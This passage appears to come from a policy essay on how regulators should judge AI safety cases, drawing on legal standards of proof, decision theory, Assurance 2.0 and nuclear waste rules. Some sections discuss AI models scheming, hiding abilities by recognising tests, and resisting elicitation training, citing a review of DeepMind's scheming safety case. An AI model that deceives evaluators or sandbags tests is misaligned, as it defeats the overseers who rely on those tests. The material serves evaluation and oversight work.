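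Simon's criticism points to a different problem, which affects how the reviewer sees the evidence. Research on coherence-based reasoning shows that people who judge a body of evidence as a whole also change their view of its parts to fit the conclusion they are moving towards. A juror who leans towards guilt may dismiss evidence that should have raised a doubt, and a tentative view can become a confident one. Information that is not evidence can also change how jurors interpret the evidence. Simon and Read (2023) have since based a broader account of bias on this kind of reasoning in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*.

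A reviewer who has come to trust a developer may therefore read an ambiguous test result as reassuring, and then count it as a further reason for trust. By the end she may feel much surer than the evidence warrants. The regulator would do better to have reviewers rate each test result in writing before they judge the whole case, and to have someone check later whether those ratings changed. It should also not treat the reviewer's final confidence as a measure of the case's strength.

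How the regulator asks about the separate claims may also matter. In Irvine's last experiment, one group gave a number for each element before judging the whole case, a second answered only yes or no on each, and a third went straight to the overall judgement. Everyone then gave numbers for the verbal probabilities, which Irvine used to look for a rule behind each person's overall figures. Irvine found no clear rule for 42% of the people who had given numbers, 57% of those who had gone straight to the whole, and 72% of those who had answered yes or no. Under a looser definition of a clear rule, people who gave numbers were still more consistent than those who answered yes or no, but no longer clearly more consistent than those who skipped the elements. Asking reviewers to tick each claim as proved or not proved may therefore prepare them poorly for judging the whole. Giving numbers seems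 to help reviewers be consistent, but most of the people who did so still averaged, so someone has to combine the claims separately, based on how they depend on one another.

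## What changes when a regulator approves a system instead of a court reaching a verdict?

A court judges something that has already happened, under a law that lists what the claimant must prove, and hears both sides. A regulator that approves an AI model predicts what will happen after its release. The developer has chosen which claims to prove, and perhaps nobody has argued against them. A mistake may also hurt people who had no part in the decision. These differences limit how much a regulator can borrow from the law.

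### From the cost of errors to a threshold

In *Addington*, the Supreme Court treated a standard of proof as a way to divide the risk of error. Decision theory turns that idea into a number. Let *p* be the probability of the top claim, *A* the cost of approving a dangerous model and *R* the cost of refusing a safe one. Approval has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and refusal has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Approval is the cheaper choice when the first figure is lower than the second, which works out as:

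- approve if *p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If a wrong approval is as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 0.5, the same as the preponderance standard. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) traces this approach to Kaplan and Cullison, who worked independently in the late 1960s. Kaplan assumed that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, which gives a threshold of about 0.91.

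The threshold applies to the top claim because *A* and *R* are the losses from decisions about the release. A false supporting claim causes no loss by itself if the model is harmless anyway. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) likewise derives a threshold for the "ultimate hypothesis" that the defendant is guilty, not for each element of the crime.

A regulator that applied the 0.99 threshold to each claim instead of to the top claim would be weighing wrong approvals against wrong refusals differently from how it had chosen to. Five claims that each have a probability of 0.99 guarantee a probability of only 0.95 for the top claim, and approving at 0.95 makes sense only if a wrong approval is at most 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal. With 100 independent claims at 0.99, the probability that all are true is 0.366. A regulator that approved on that argument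 alone would be treating the refusal of a safe model as a worse mistake than the approval of an unsafe one.

The formula should define *A* as how much better it is to refuse a dangerous model than to approve it, and *R* as how much better it is to approve a safe model than to refuse it. This answers Laurence Tribe's 1971 objection that the formula seems to ignore the harms and benefits of correct decisions. But then knowing that one error is ten times as bad as the other is no longer enough to set the threshold. Jellema reports that Laudan and Saunders found proposals that all used the ten-to-one ratio but produced thresholds from 55% to 95%, because they valued correct verdicts differently. A regulator could make a similar mistake by counting the lost benefits of a safe model as the harm of refusing it, and then counting the same benefits again as a reward for approving it. This would double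 *R* and lower the threshold from 0.99 to 0.98.

### Who sets the costs?

People disagree widely about how bad each kind of error is. In a study that Jellema describes, Scurich and John asked former mental patients and psychiatrists about physical restraints in hospitals. The median former patient thought one unnecessary use was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. Under the formula, restraint would be justified only when the need for it was 99.3% certain if we used the patients' answer, but at 12.5% if we used the psychiatrists'. Judges' answers ranged from 1% to 56% when researchers asked them how probable violence should be before a court commits someone for a short time. AI developers and the people exposed to cyberattacks may disagree just as widely.

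It is unclear whether any numerical threshold makes sense for the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe "would appear to be infinite". The threshold would then be 1, and no evidence could justify a release with even a negligible chance of such an outcome. They suggest the British principle that a company must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets it stop when the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That principle helps to decide how much more a developer must do, but it does not determine how sure the regulator must be that the developer has described the remaining risk correctly.

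*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends setting lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes, as aviation regulators do. A regulator can do this without quantifying the harm of a catastrophe, but each probability it chooses still implies a judgment about how bad that outcome would be.

Jellema's own method is to propose how bad each error is relative to the other, calculate the threshold, and revise the proposal if the threshold seems unreasonable. Jellema tries this on an imaginary law that allows courts to detain repeat violent offenders for up to two years of treatment. Assuming that releasing a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one gave a threshold of about 10%, which Jellema thought far too low. Treating the two errors as closer to equally bad raised it to about 50%, the figure Jellema had set out to justify. The method opens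 the assumptions to criticism, but it also makes it easy to arrive at the threshold one wanted. A regulator should therefore decide how bad each error is before a developer with a finished model is waiting for an answer.

Some of the scholars Jellema cites would leave this choice to lawmakers and appeal judges. Otherwise, technical experts may make it without anyone noticing. The designers of HART, a British tool for predicting crime, treated underestimating a person's risk as a worse error than overestimating it, and set the tool accordingly. A court that sees only the label "high risk" cannot tell how much of it reflects evidence and how much reflects the designers' caution. Claim 4 of the cyberattack case, that a score below the danger line means no material help, has the same problem, because a developer that draws the line has partly decided how much risk the public should bear.

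### Proof about the future

Jellema thinks decision theory suits preventive detention better than ordinary criminal trials. Punishing a past crime involves guilt and what the offender deserves, which are hard to weigh against practical benefits, whereas prevention is about consequences. Predictions are also a matter of probability under any theory of evidence.

Günther defends decision theory for ordinary trials by leaving most consequences out. On this account a judge should aim only to give wrongdoers the punishment they deserve and to spare everyone else. Whether a conviction would deter other people, or keep a dangerous person off the streets, should not count. The threshold then depends on one quantity, *s*, which is how many times worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal:

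- convict if the probability of guilt exceeds *s* / (*s* + 1)

As an illustration, Günther counts every three years in prison as one unit of severity. A thirty-year sentence for murder gives an *s* of 10 and a threshold of 91%, while the maximum Dutch penalty for shoplifting gives a threshold of about 57%. Günther leaves open how to measure severity properly.

A regulator must consider the consequences, because its job is to control them. It also cannot assume, as Günther does, that the threshold will always be above 50%. Suppose a developer wants to release an update that repairs a dangerous fault in a model already in use. Refusing a good update could easily do more harm than approving a bad one, and the formula would then set the threshold for approval below 50%.

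A regulator also needs to treat the starting probability differently. Günther derives it from the presumption of innocence. A judge with a threshold of 0.9 should start with a probability of guilt of 0.1, and to convict, the judge then needs evidence more than 81 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if not. The same rule would give a cautious regulator a definite starting point, which the presumption of danger lacks. A regulator with a threshold of 0.99 would start by giving the top claim a probability of 0.01, and would require evidence more than 9,801 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

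But this counts the harm of a wrong approval twice. Suppose that half of all comparable models are safe. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9,801 then makes the top claim about 99.99% probable, so a regulator that demands such evidence is in effect treating a wrong approval as 9,801 times as bad as a wrong refusal, not 99 times. There are reasons to accept this in a criminal trial. Günther argues that a starting probability based on statistics would depend on an arbitrary choice of comparison group, and could even lead to a conviction without evidence. A regulator also has trouble choosing a comparison group, but it is trying to forecast harm, so it should start from its best estimate of the probability that the model is safe and let how bad each error would be affect only the threshold.

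Some laws on committing people to hospital require proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the person is "likely" to do serious harm. Christopher Slobogin, a legal scholar, has called this a possible "sleight of hand", because the strict standard applies to confidence in the prediction, while the risk itself may be modest. A safety case can mislead in the same way. A regulator that requires 99% confidence that the yearly chance of disaster is below 1 in 20 has set a strict standard of proof for a very weak claim.

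A developer can earn more confidence by leaving a margin for error. Jellema describes a calculation by Vars for a tool that predicts reoffending. To be 90% confident that someone's true risk was above 50%, a court needed a prediction of at least 65%. The extra 15 points allowed for error in the tool. Clymer and colleagues ask AI developers for a similar margin. If a model fails even at much easier versions of a dangerous task, moderate errors in the tests matter less.

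A regulator can also reverse its decision. Courts usually review preventive detention at intervals, which limits the harm of detaining the wrong person. Similarly, Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking a safety case after approval and to revoke the approval if new evidence undermines it. If the harm builds up slowly and the developer can take the model offline, this reduces the harm from a wrong approval and so lowers the threshold for approval. Revoking approval does little once the developer has published the model for anyone to download.

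### Claims that the developer chooses

A plaintiff who proves carelessness, causation and damage has shown that the defendant is liable, because the law defines liability for negligence that way. No such definition backs a developer's list of claims, so proving every claim on it does not by itself show that the system is safe. The developer may keep splitting a doubtful claim until each part passes, or may leave out the route by which the model would actually do harm.

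For example, Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Its two main claims were that a model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm this way, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. The company's tests supported the second claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a paper by six outside reviewers, found much less support for the first. The argument that a model would need such stealth rested mainly on an analogy with human employees, whom ordinary oversight has usually prevented from sabotaging the company.

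The reviewers looked for counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Neither event required stealth. They are imperfect evidence about scheming, because both were accidents and Knight's loss was below the reviewers' own financial minimum of $1 billion for severe harm. But they show that a single change can do great damage before ordinary controls stop it, which is a good reason to demand more evidence for the claim about stealth.

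A regulator checking each claim could have caught that weakness because Google DeepMind had stated the claim, but it could not have caught an omission in the same way. The reviewers could not tell whether the case was meant to cover a person misusing a scheming model, or harm from simple mistakes. They also found that the case did not define "severe harm", and that "internal deployment" might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

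Even a regulator that judges the case as a whole can't say how probable the top claim is until its meaning is settled. The regulator could take over part of the legislature's role by writing the top claim itself, including the harms, users and period it covers. The developer would still choose how to support the claim.

### Three explanations of a low test score

The safe explanation for the low score in the cyberattack case is that the model lacks the ability. Two rival explanations are that the testers failed to draw the ability out, and that the model has the ability but behaved differently because it detected the test.

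Allen and Pardo's test for civil cases is whether the safe explanation is better than the alternatives. Suppose a reviewer gives the three explanations the probabilities in the middle column below. A second team with better tools and more time then also gets a low score. The reviewer thinks this team would have missed a real ability one time in three, but that a model able to recognise the first tests would recognise these too.

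| Explanation | After the first low score | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | 50% | 62.5% |
| It has the ability, but the tests were weak | 30% | 12.5% |
| It has the ability, but recognised the tests | 20% | 25% |

The safe explanation is the best of the three from the start, and the second result makes it more probable. Yet the chance that the model is dangerous is still 37.5%. The last explanation has also become more probable, because a low score is as likely under it as under the safe one. More tests of the same kind cannot distinguish between these two, so the developer needs evidence that would look different if the model were recognising tests.

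"The best explanation" is therefore much too weak a standard for approval. The criminal standard, under which a plausible innocent explanation can block a conviction, is a closer model. A regulator using the equivalent standard would approve a system only if no plausible unsafe explanation remained. What counts as plausible depends partly on how bad each kind of error would be. If approval requires a 99% probability that the system is safe, all the unsafe explanations together may have a probability of no more than 1%, so a single one at 2% is enough for refusal. Twenty at 0.1% each are also enough, although a reviewer who considered them one at a time might dismiss every one.

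Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a model failed tests of a dangerous ability only because the tests were weak. Experts carry out the dangerous task, or a safe substitute for it, and the developer trains the model on their demonstrations. If the model still fails, it is less likely that better prompts would have revealed the ability. In 2024 they considered this the best method available, but said researchers did not understand well when it works. They also noted that a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training.

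### Who argues against the developer?

In a trial, the opposing side has a strong reason to look for a rival explanation of the evidence, but a safety case may have no opposing side. Buhl and colleagues allow the reviewer to be someone inside the company, and even an independent reviewer starts from a document whose author wants approval.

A British military patrol aircraft, a Nimrod, crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed obvious risks. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of the military's safety cases. The inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong.

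Clymer and colleagues would go further and put the AI system "on trial". Outside experts would write a separate risk case arguing that the system is dangerous, and the regulator would read it alongside the developer's safety case. The two sides would answer each other, partly in person, as in the advisory committee meetings of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration. The regulator could pay for the risk case to ensure that at least as much expert work goes into it as into the safety case.

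Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. The second point is correct, but it weakens the first, because Haddon-Cave's risk case was not an opposing case written by outsiders, and the ministry made no decision about that idea. *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, the MAA External Audit Panel's audit of the military air-safety regulator that the ministry set up after the inquiry, records that the ministry rejected the new title because "name changes will add confusion", and said that it would achieve the intent without one. The ministry accepted much of the substance, including a definition centred on managing risk. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, welcomed its acceptance of 80 of the inquiry's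 84 recommendations. Feakins and colleagues have a stronger objection when they say that Clymer and colleagues explain their proposal only briefly.

The review of Google DeepMind's safety case gives some idea of how an opposing case might work. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. With little help from the company, they read the case separately and noted their doubts, made their own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, and developed three counter-cases. They had not seen any hazard analysis Google DeepMind may have done, so they could criticise the published argument much more easily than the evidence behind it. A party to an American lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other side, and anyone writing a risk case would need a similar right.

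An opponent can always think of another way a model might be dangerous, so the regulator also needs a rule for when the developer must respond. It could require a risk case to include evidence for each rival explanation, or at least a reason to think it probable enough to matter at the chosen threshold. The developer would then have to answer that explanation, because the burden of proof remains with the developer. Failure to find a plausible rival is good evidence for the top claim if a strong team of opponents had months to work and full access to the model, but very little evidence if the team had only a week and the public documents.

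## How do safety engineers decide whether a safety case is good enough?

In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning of a safety case. In the cyberattack case, one defeater is that the model recognised the tests, and another is that the scoring script has a bug. Assurance 2.0, the method from which Barrett and colleagues took their calculations, has a detailed procedure for handling defeaters. Reviewers who follow it apply a strict standard to each element of the argument, then consider together the doubts they have decided to tolerate.

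### Checking the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe a review that runs roughly as follows:

1. Reviewers, or software, check that the argument is valid. Every claim must lead up to a single top claim and rest in the end on evidence or on an openly stated assumption.
2. Reviewers read the justification for each step and decide whether the argument is sound. The supporting claims must guarantee the claim above them, and the evidence must be strong enough.
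3. Developers and reviewers look for defeaters and resolve each one.
4. If it would help, they estimate how probable the claims are.
5. They decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

In the second step, belief must be "indefeasible", meaning that reviewers must be confident that no remaining doubt could change their decision. They do not have to be certain, but no probability, however high, is enough.

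Bloomfield and Rushby do not accept a step whose supporting claims make its conclusion only likely, and treat it as a fallacy or a sign that a claim is missing. Suppose a developer shows that its model gives no material help with four kinds of cyberattack, and concludes that it gives none with any kind. The missing claim is that no other kind matters, and the developer has to add it as a side-claim and support it. Such claims can matter more than the rest. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) attribute the failures of modern aircraft to safety requirements that did not deal properly with the hazards, and none to systems that failed to meet their requirements.

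The method also separates what the evidence measured from what it is supposed to show. In the cyberattack case, claim 3 reports a score and claim 4 interprets it. An interpretation can be wrong even when the measurement is accurate. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat. It found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the count left out every aircraft shot down. Aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back, so the engines needed the armour.

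Reviewers should look for evidence for each claim separately, because evidence can make a combined claim more likely without supporting every part of it. Suppose someone draws a playing card and reports that it is an ace. The probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red is still 1 in 2. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that when evidence supports a combined claim, reviewers need indefeasible support for every part of it. Strong test results could likewise raise the probability of the cyberattack case as a whole without providing any evidence for claim 5, the forecast that nothing relevant will change.

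### When someone raises a defeater

As soon as someone attaches a defeater to an argument, reviewers can no longer treat the argument as sound. What happens next depends on the investigation:

| Result for the defeater | Status of the claim it challenges | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet resolved | Unsupported | Investigates further |
| Shown to be true | Unsupported | Changes the argument, and perhaps the system |
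| Shown to be false | Judged as if nobody had raised the defeater | Keeps the record for later reviewers |
| Accepted as a residual doubt | Judged as if nobody had raised the defeater | Shows that the risk is small enough |

An unsupported claim makes the claim above it unsupported, and so on up to the top. Suppose a reviewer of the cyberattack case objects that real users will connect the model to a tool that the testers never tried. Until someone resolves this objection, claim 2, that the tests drew out the model's full ability, is unsupported, and so is the top claim, however good the evidence for the other four. The developer might repeat the tests with the tool and get the same low score, which would refute the defeater. A high score would confirm it, and the developer would have to add a safeguard, restrict the release or give up the argument.

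Even a true defeater usually makes the claim it challenges unsupported, not false, because the defeater may only raise doubt about the claim. If a supporting claim is false, the claim above it is also only unsupported, because it may be true for other reasons. Concluding that it is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which means inferring "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A".

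Under this rule, one unanswered objection blocks approval. Since an opponent can always raise another objection, the method allows the developer to leave some doubts unresolved.

### Deciding which doubts to accept

Reviewers accept a residual doubt only if its risk is below a threshold for concern. The risk depends on how likely they are to be wrong in setting the doubt aside and how bad the worst result would be. A doubt that exceeds the threshold by itself is "significant", and the developer has to remove it or reduce the risk. "Minor" doubts are each below the threshold but might exceed it together, so reviewers accept them only if their combined risk stays below it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of warnings from an automatic code checker that people have to review by hand, where "10 might be OK, but not 100". "Negligible" doubts stay below the threshold even when there are many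 of them.

This is a whole-case judgement, because 100 doubts can be too many even if each would be acceptable alone. But it covers only recorded doubts. Suppose reviewers have answered every defeater in the cyberattack case and accepted all five claims, but are privately only 95% sure of each. The list of residual doubts is then empty, yet the chance that at least one claim is false could be as high as 25%. Bloomfield and Rushby might reply that someone who is only 95% sure does not have indefeasible belief. That may be right, but the term has no figure attached, so two careful reviewers could set different thresholds.

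The estimates in step 4 could reveal this accumulated doubt, but Bloomfield and Rushby give them only a supporting role and stress that the absolute values "carry little significance". According to *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about the software for Assurance 2.0, probabilistic doubt "is not used for overall decisions". In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) had already argued that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. They use the figures to compare two arguments about the same system, find the weak parts of an argument, and decide how much less work a less dangerous component needs.

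A regulator that wants to limit the total doubt would have to rely on the figures more than the method's designers do. Or it could require reviewers to record a residual doubt whenever they accept a claim without being nearly certain of it, so that these doubts also count towards the total.

### Counting eliminated doubts

Some engineers start from the doubts instead of the claims. In eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed for safety cases, a claim earns confidence as the developer rules out reasons why it might be false. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists the three kinds of defeater that the method uses:

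- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim might be false, for example that users have already found a prompt that makes the model far more capable.
- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a bug in the scoring script.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. The score may be accurate, for instance, but the danger line may be in the wrong place.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein express confidence as a count. If a developer has identified ten doubts about claim 2 and eliminated eight, the claim gets 8|10, read as "eight out of ten". They call this a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed testing scientific ideas by elimination. The notation comes from L. Jonathan Cohen, the philosopher who started the debate over the conjunction paradox.

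A score of 8|10 does not mean that the claim is 80% likely to be true, and it does not show a regulator which doubts remain. The remaining two might be that some test questions contain spelling mistakes and that one tester was new to the job, or they might be that the testers left out an important tool and that the model recognised the tests. Both cases score 8|10. A less thorough developer that thought of only the eight doubts it could answer would score 8|8. A developer could also turn 8|10 into 18|20 without doing any more work, by dividing one eliminated doubt, about poor prompts, into eleven doubts about particular types of prompt.

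Cohen's own version avoids some of these problems because it is a ranking. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, explains it with Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put sugar on blue cardboard and checked whether the bees came back to it. The bees might have been following the cardboard's smell or shape, so he varied those too. In Cohen's scheme, scientists in each field list the factors that could prove a hypothesis false, with the most important first. Each test varies a new factor along with all the earlier ones, so a hypothesis that passes the fourth of six tests has also passed the first three, and its grade is 4|6.

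A hypothesis graded 4|6 has better support than one graded 3|6 in the same field, but the grades do not show how much better. Repeating a test cannot raise the grade, because it does not cover any new circumstances. The grades also cannot be multiplied, so the product rule, which produces the paradox, does not apply to them. Cohen considered counting the tests that a hypothesis had passed, but rejected the idea because some factors matter far more than others. In research on birds' plumage, for example, whether the birds are mating is probably more important than the temperature. He also saw no basis for comparing counts between fields.

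Graydon found that two proposals for safety cases had turned Cohen's ranking into a quantity for use in arithmetic. He recommended renaming the new measure and telling regulators and developers that its validity still needed careful study. A regulator could stay closer to Cohen's meaning by publishing an ordered list of doubts for each common type of claim. A developer claiming that its tests drew out a model's full ability would then have to address missing tools before getting any credit for correcting spelling mistakes.

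A list of defeaters can still be very useful to a reviewer if it includes more than the total number. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of superficial and "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and proposes a standard record for each defeater that describes its possible impact and the reasons for including or dismissing it. Reviewers can then check whether the developer dismissed a doubt for a good reason.

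### Do the calculations work?

Many researchers have tried to calculate confidence in a whole safety case. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such methods for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory (which can leave some belief uncommitted to either a claim or its negation) or something closely related, and one took a weighted average.

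Dempster-Shafer methods often use Dempster's rule to combine opinions. Suppose two independent reviewers each believe a claim to degree 0.6 and leave the other 0.4 uncommitted. The rule multiplies the two uncommitted parts to get 0.16, which leaves a combined belief of 0.84 that the claim is true. When the reviewers contradict each other, the rule discards the contradictory part and scales up the rest. Researchers disagree about whether this is reasonable and have proposed many other rules.

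Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each method's published example to check that they understood it. They then looked for a variation that gave an implausible answer, keeping the original structure and settings where they could so that nobody could blame the result on misuse. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods, though Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all twelve had failed. Only two of the methods had been assessed empirically. The usual evidence for a method was one example with a believable result, which could not show that the method was reliable. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

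Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of the counterexamples. In one, a claim rests on 20 others, 19 with high confidence and one with very low confidence, and most methods still give the claim high confidence. In another, two supporting claims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but replacing the stronger one with ten smaller claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. A third uses a Bayesian network for an argument that a system is safe because its developer has eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system is safe falls only from about 90.0% to 86.4%.

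Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would not make these mistakes, because reviewers reject weak claims before they calculate anything and would never accept a hazard list that was almost certainly incomplete. This is a good defence against the extreme examples, but it depends on a minimum standard for each claim, and the method does not specify how high that standard is. An average could still hide any moderately weak claim that reviewers let through.

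The problem matters because Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method also uses averages in some steps. In their example, a developer attributes 60% of the risk to one hazard, 30% to another and 10% to everything else. Reviewers are 90%, 95% and 80% confident in the claims about these three parts. The weighted average is 90.5%, and multiplying it by 99% confidence that the division is complete gives 89.6%. This calculation is right if the system will face only one of the three situations, with those probabilities, but a released AI model is likely to face all of them. If the top claim is that the model will be safe in all three, every supporting claim has to be true, and the probability of that is between 65% and 80%. Reviewers therefore need to know what the top claim covers before choosing a formula.

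### Current research and practice

In May 2026 Herd and colleagues proposed rules for calculating confidence through an entire argument, using a relative of Dempster-Shafer theory called Subjective Logic. For each claim or item of evidence, an assessor states a degree of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* favourable observations and *s* unfavourable ones, these are:

- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
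- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The 2 is the usual setting for a claim that is either true or false, and a higher number would make uncertainty shrink more slowly as evidence accumulates. Eighteen favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.10. To get a single probability, the assessor multiplies the uncertainty by a base rate, which is the probability the claim would have without any evidence, and adds the result to the belief. People often set the base rate at 0.5, which gives 0.95 here. A regulator that presumes danger might set it at 0, which gives 0.90. If the threshold were 0.95, the claim would pass with a base rate of 0.5 and fail with a base rate of 0.

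Herd and colleagues also require the developer to justify each inference by judging how far the conclusion would hold if the premise were true and how far it would hold if the premise were false. In terms of ordinary probabilities, suppose a premise is 90% likely to be true, and the conclusion is 95% likely if the premise is true and 30% likely if it is false. The conclusion is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 88.5% likely. The developer must therefore state how much of its confidence does not depend on the argument it has given. Herd and colleagues illustrate their rules with a simple example, so their proposal still needs the kind of testing that Graydon and Holloway called for.

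Engineers who work on safety cases have little enthusiasm for such methods. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber, 2025) reviewed several earlier studies and added a new one. Bloomfield and Rushby report that participants doubted that anyone could reduce a nuanced assessment "to a number", or that the resulting numbers were trustworthy. Graydon and Holloway's results suggest that they had good reason. But engineers who distrust the calculations still need some way to allow for the number of things that could be wrong. An unaided overall impression is unlikely to do this well, since most of the people in Irvine's experiments averaged.

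Assurance 2.0 is also hard to apply to frontier AI because it expects developers to understand almost completely how their system works, and nobody understands a large AI model that well. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby judge that tests which treat the model as a black box, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), provide "very low confidence". They recommend putting a simpler component around the model to check its behaviour, since people can often show that a checker works even when they cannot show that the system it checks does. In the cyberattack case, the developer might add a filter that blocks attack code. The top claim would then depend partly on the filter, and the developer would have to show that users could not get around it.

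### The system around the model

A reviewer who considers only the model may miss much of what makes a release safe or dangerous. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a single case for the whole system, including its users and surroundings. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The case should weigh safety against other values such as fairness and privacy, connect technical claims with social and ethical ones, and follow established safety practice, such as basing requirements on an analysis of hazards. It brings together four arguments:

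- an ethical argument about the trade-offs and whether the people affected can accept them;
- a safety argument for the system in which the AI works, such as a vehicle or a hospital procedure;
- an argument for any model trained for one particular purpose;
- an argument for any general-purpose model, covering its dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

Habli and colleagues point out that claims about a model's dangerous capabilities often contain hidden assumptions about society. A model that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon causes harm only if someone has the intention and resources to use that help. Whether a model gives "material help" with a cyberattack depends on what attackers can already do and how well their targets defend themselves, and both may change while the model stays the same. If the developer states these assumptions as separate claims, reviewers can attach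 defeaters to them.

A regulator that checked the four arguments only separately could miss a conflict between them. For example, the model's developer might assume that a hospital's doctors would catch the model's mistakes, while the hospital assumed that the model made very few.

There is little evidence about how well safety cases, or the methods of reviewing them, work. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' complaint that there is no robust evidence that safety cases are an effective way to regulate, and say that industries adopt them largely because the approach seems sensible. Engineers therefore cannot yet tell a regulator which review method would lead to the fewest approvals of dangerous systems.

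## What have regulators of nuclear power, nuclear waste and aircraft required?

Regulators have had to choose standards without good evidence about which work best, and at least one has tried both judging each part separately and judging the whole. In 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a separate numerical requirement for each of the main barriers that keep buried nuclear waste away from people. In 2001 it left those requirements out of its rule for Yucca Mountain, a proposed burial site in Nevada, and chose to judge the repository as a whole.

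### Two rules for burying nuclear waste

The 1983 rule was still in force in July 2026 for sites other than Yucca Mountain. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical Criteria* for those sites give three figures for the time after a repository closes:

- The waste containers must hold almost all of the waste for a period that the NRC chooses, between 300 and 1,000 years.
- After that, no more than about one part in 100,000 of each radioactive substance may escape each year from the containers and the structure around them.
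- Groundwater must take at least 1,000 years to travel from the repository area to the outside environment by the fastest likely route.

The whole repository must also meet the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) limits on radioactive releases. A repository therefore normally has to meet the three figures, but meeting them is not enough for a licence. The NRC may change a figure for a particular site if the whole repository still meets the EPA's limits under the conditions that engineers expect.

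When the NRC proposed the Yucca Mountain rule in 1999, it explained why it had set these floors. In the early 1980s, methods for calculating how a repository would perform over thousands of years were still new. The NRC had considered a single requirement for the whole system, which most commenters on its draft preferred, but it thought a single limit would not make clear how much confidence it needed to grant a licence. It hoped to gain that confidence from separate barriers that were independent of one another and easy to assess.

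NRC staff tested the idea on a simple model of a repository. In many cases, meeting the barrier figures made the repository more likely to meet the overall limits that the staff expected the EPA to set. But the staff could not show that meeting the barrier figures was enough to keep a repository within those limits, or that a repository within the limits would also meet the barrier figures.

In 1995 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences advised against requirements for separate parts of the system, because they "might result in suboptimal design". Suppose the containers at one site would last 100,000 years, but groundwater would leave the area in 900 years. The site would fail the groundwater requirement, so the developer might move to one where the water travels more slowly but corrodes the containers much faster. The committee also found that scientists could assess the proposed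 site's geology over about a million years. That undercut the NRC's main reason for setting minimum requirements for each part, which was that nobody could calculate how the whole system would perform.

The NRC came to agree, concluding after 15 years of working with the barrier figures that they were neither independent nor easy to determine. How long a container lasts and how fast waste escapes both depend on how much water gets in, so one mistake about the water could make both estimates wrong. The NRC also acknowledged that it had never derived the figures from a level of risk or radiation dose. They came largely from general judgements about what engineers could and could not calculate.

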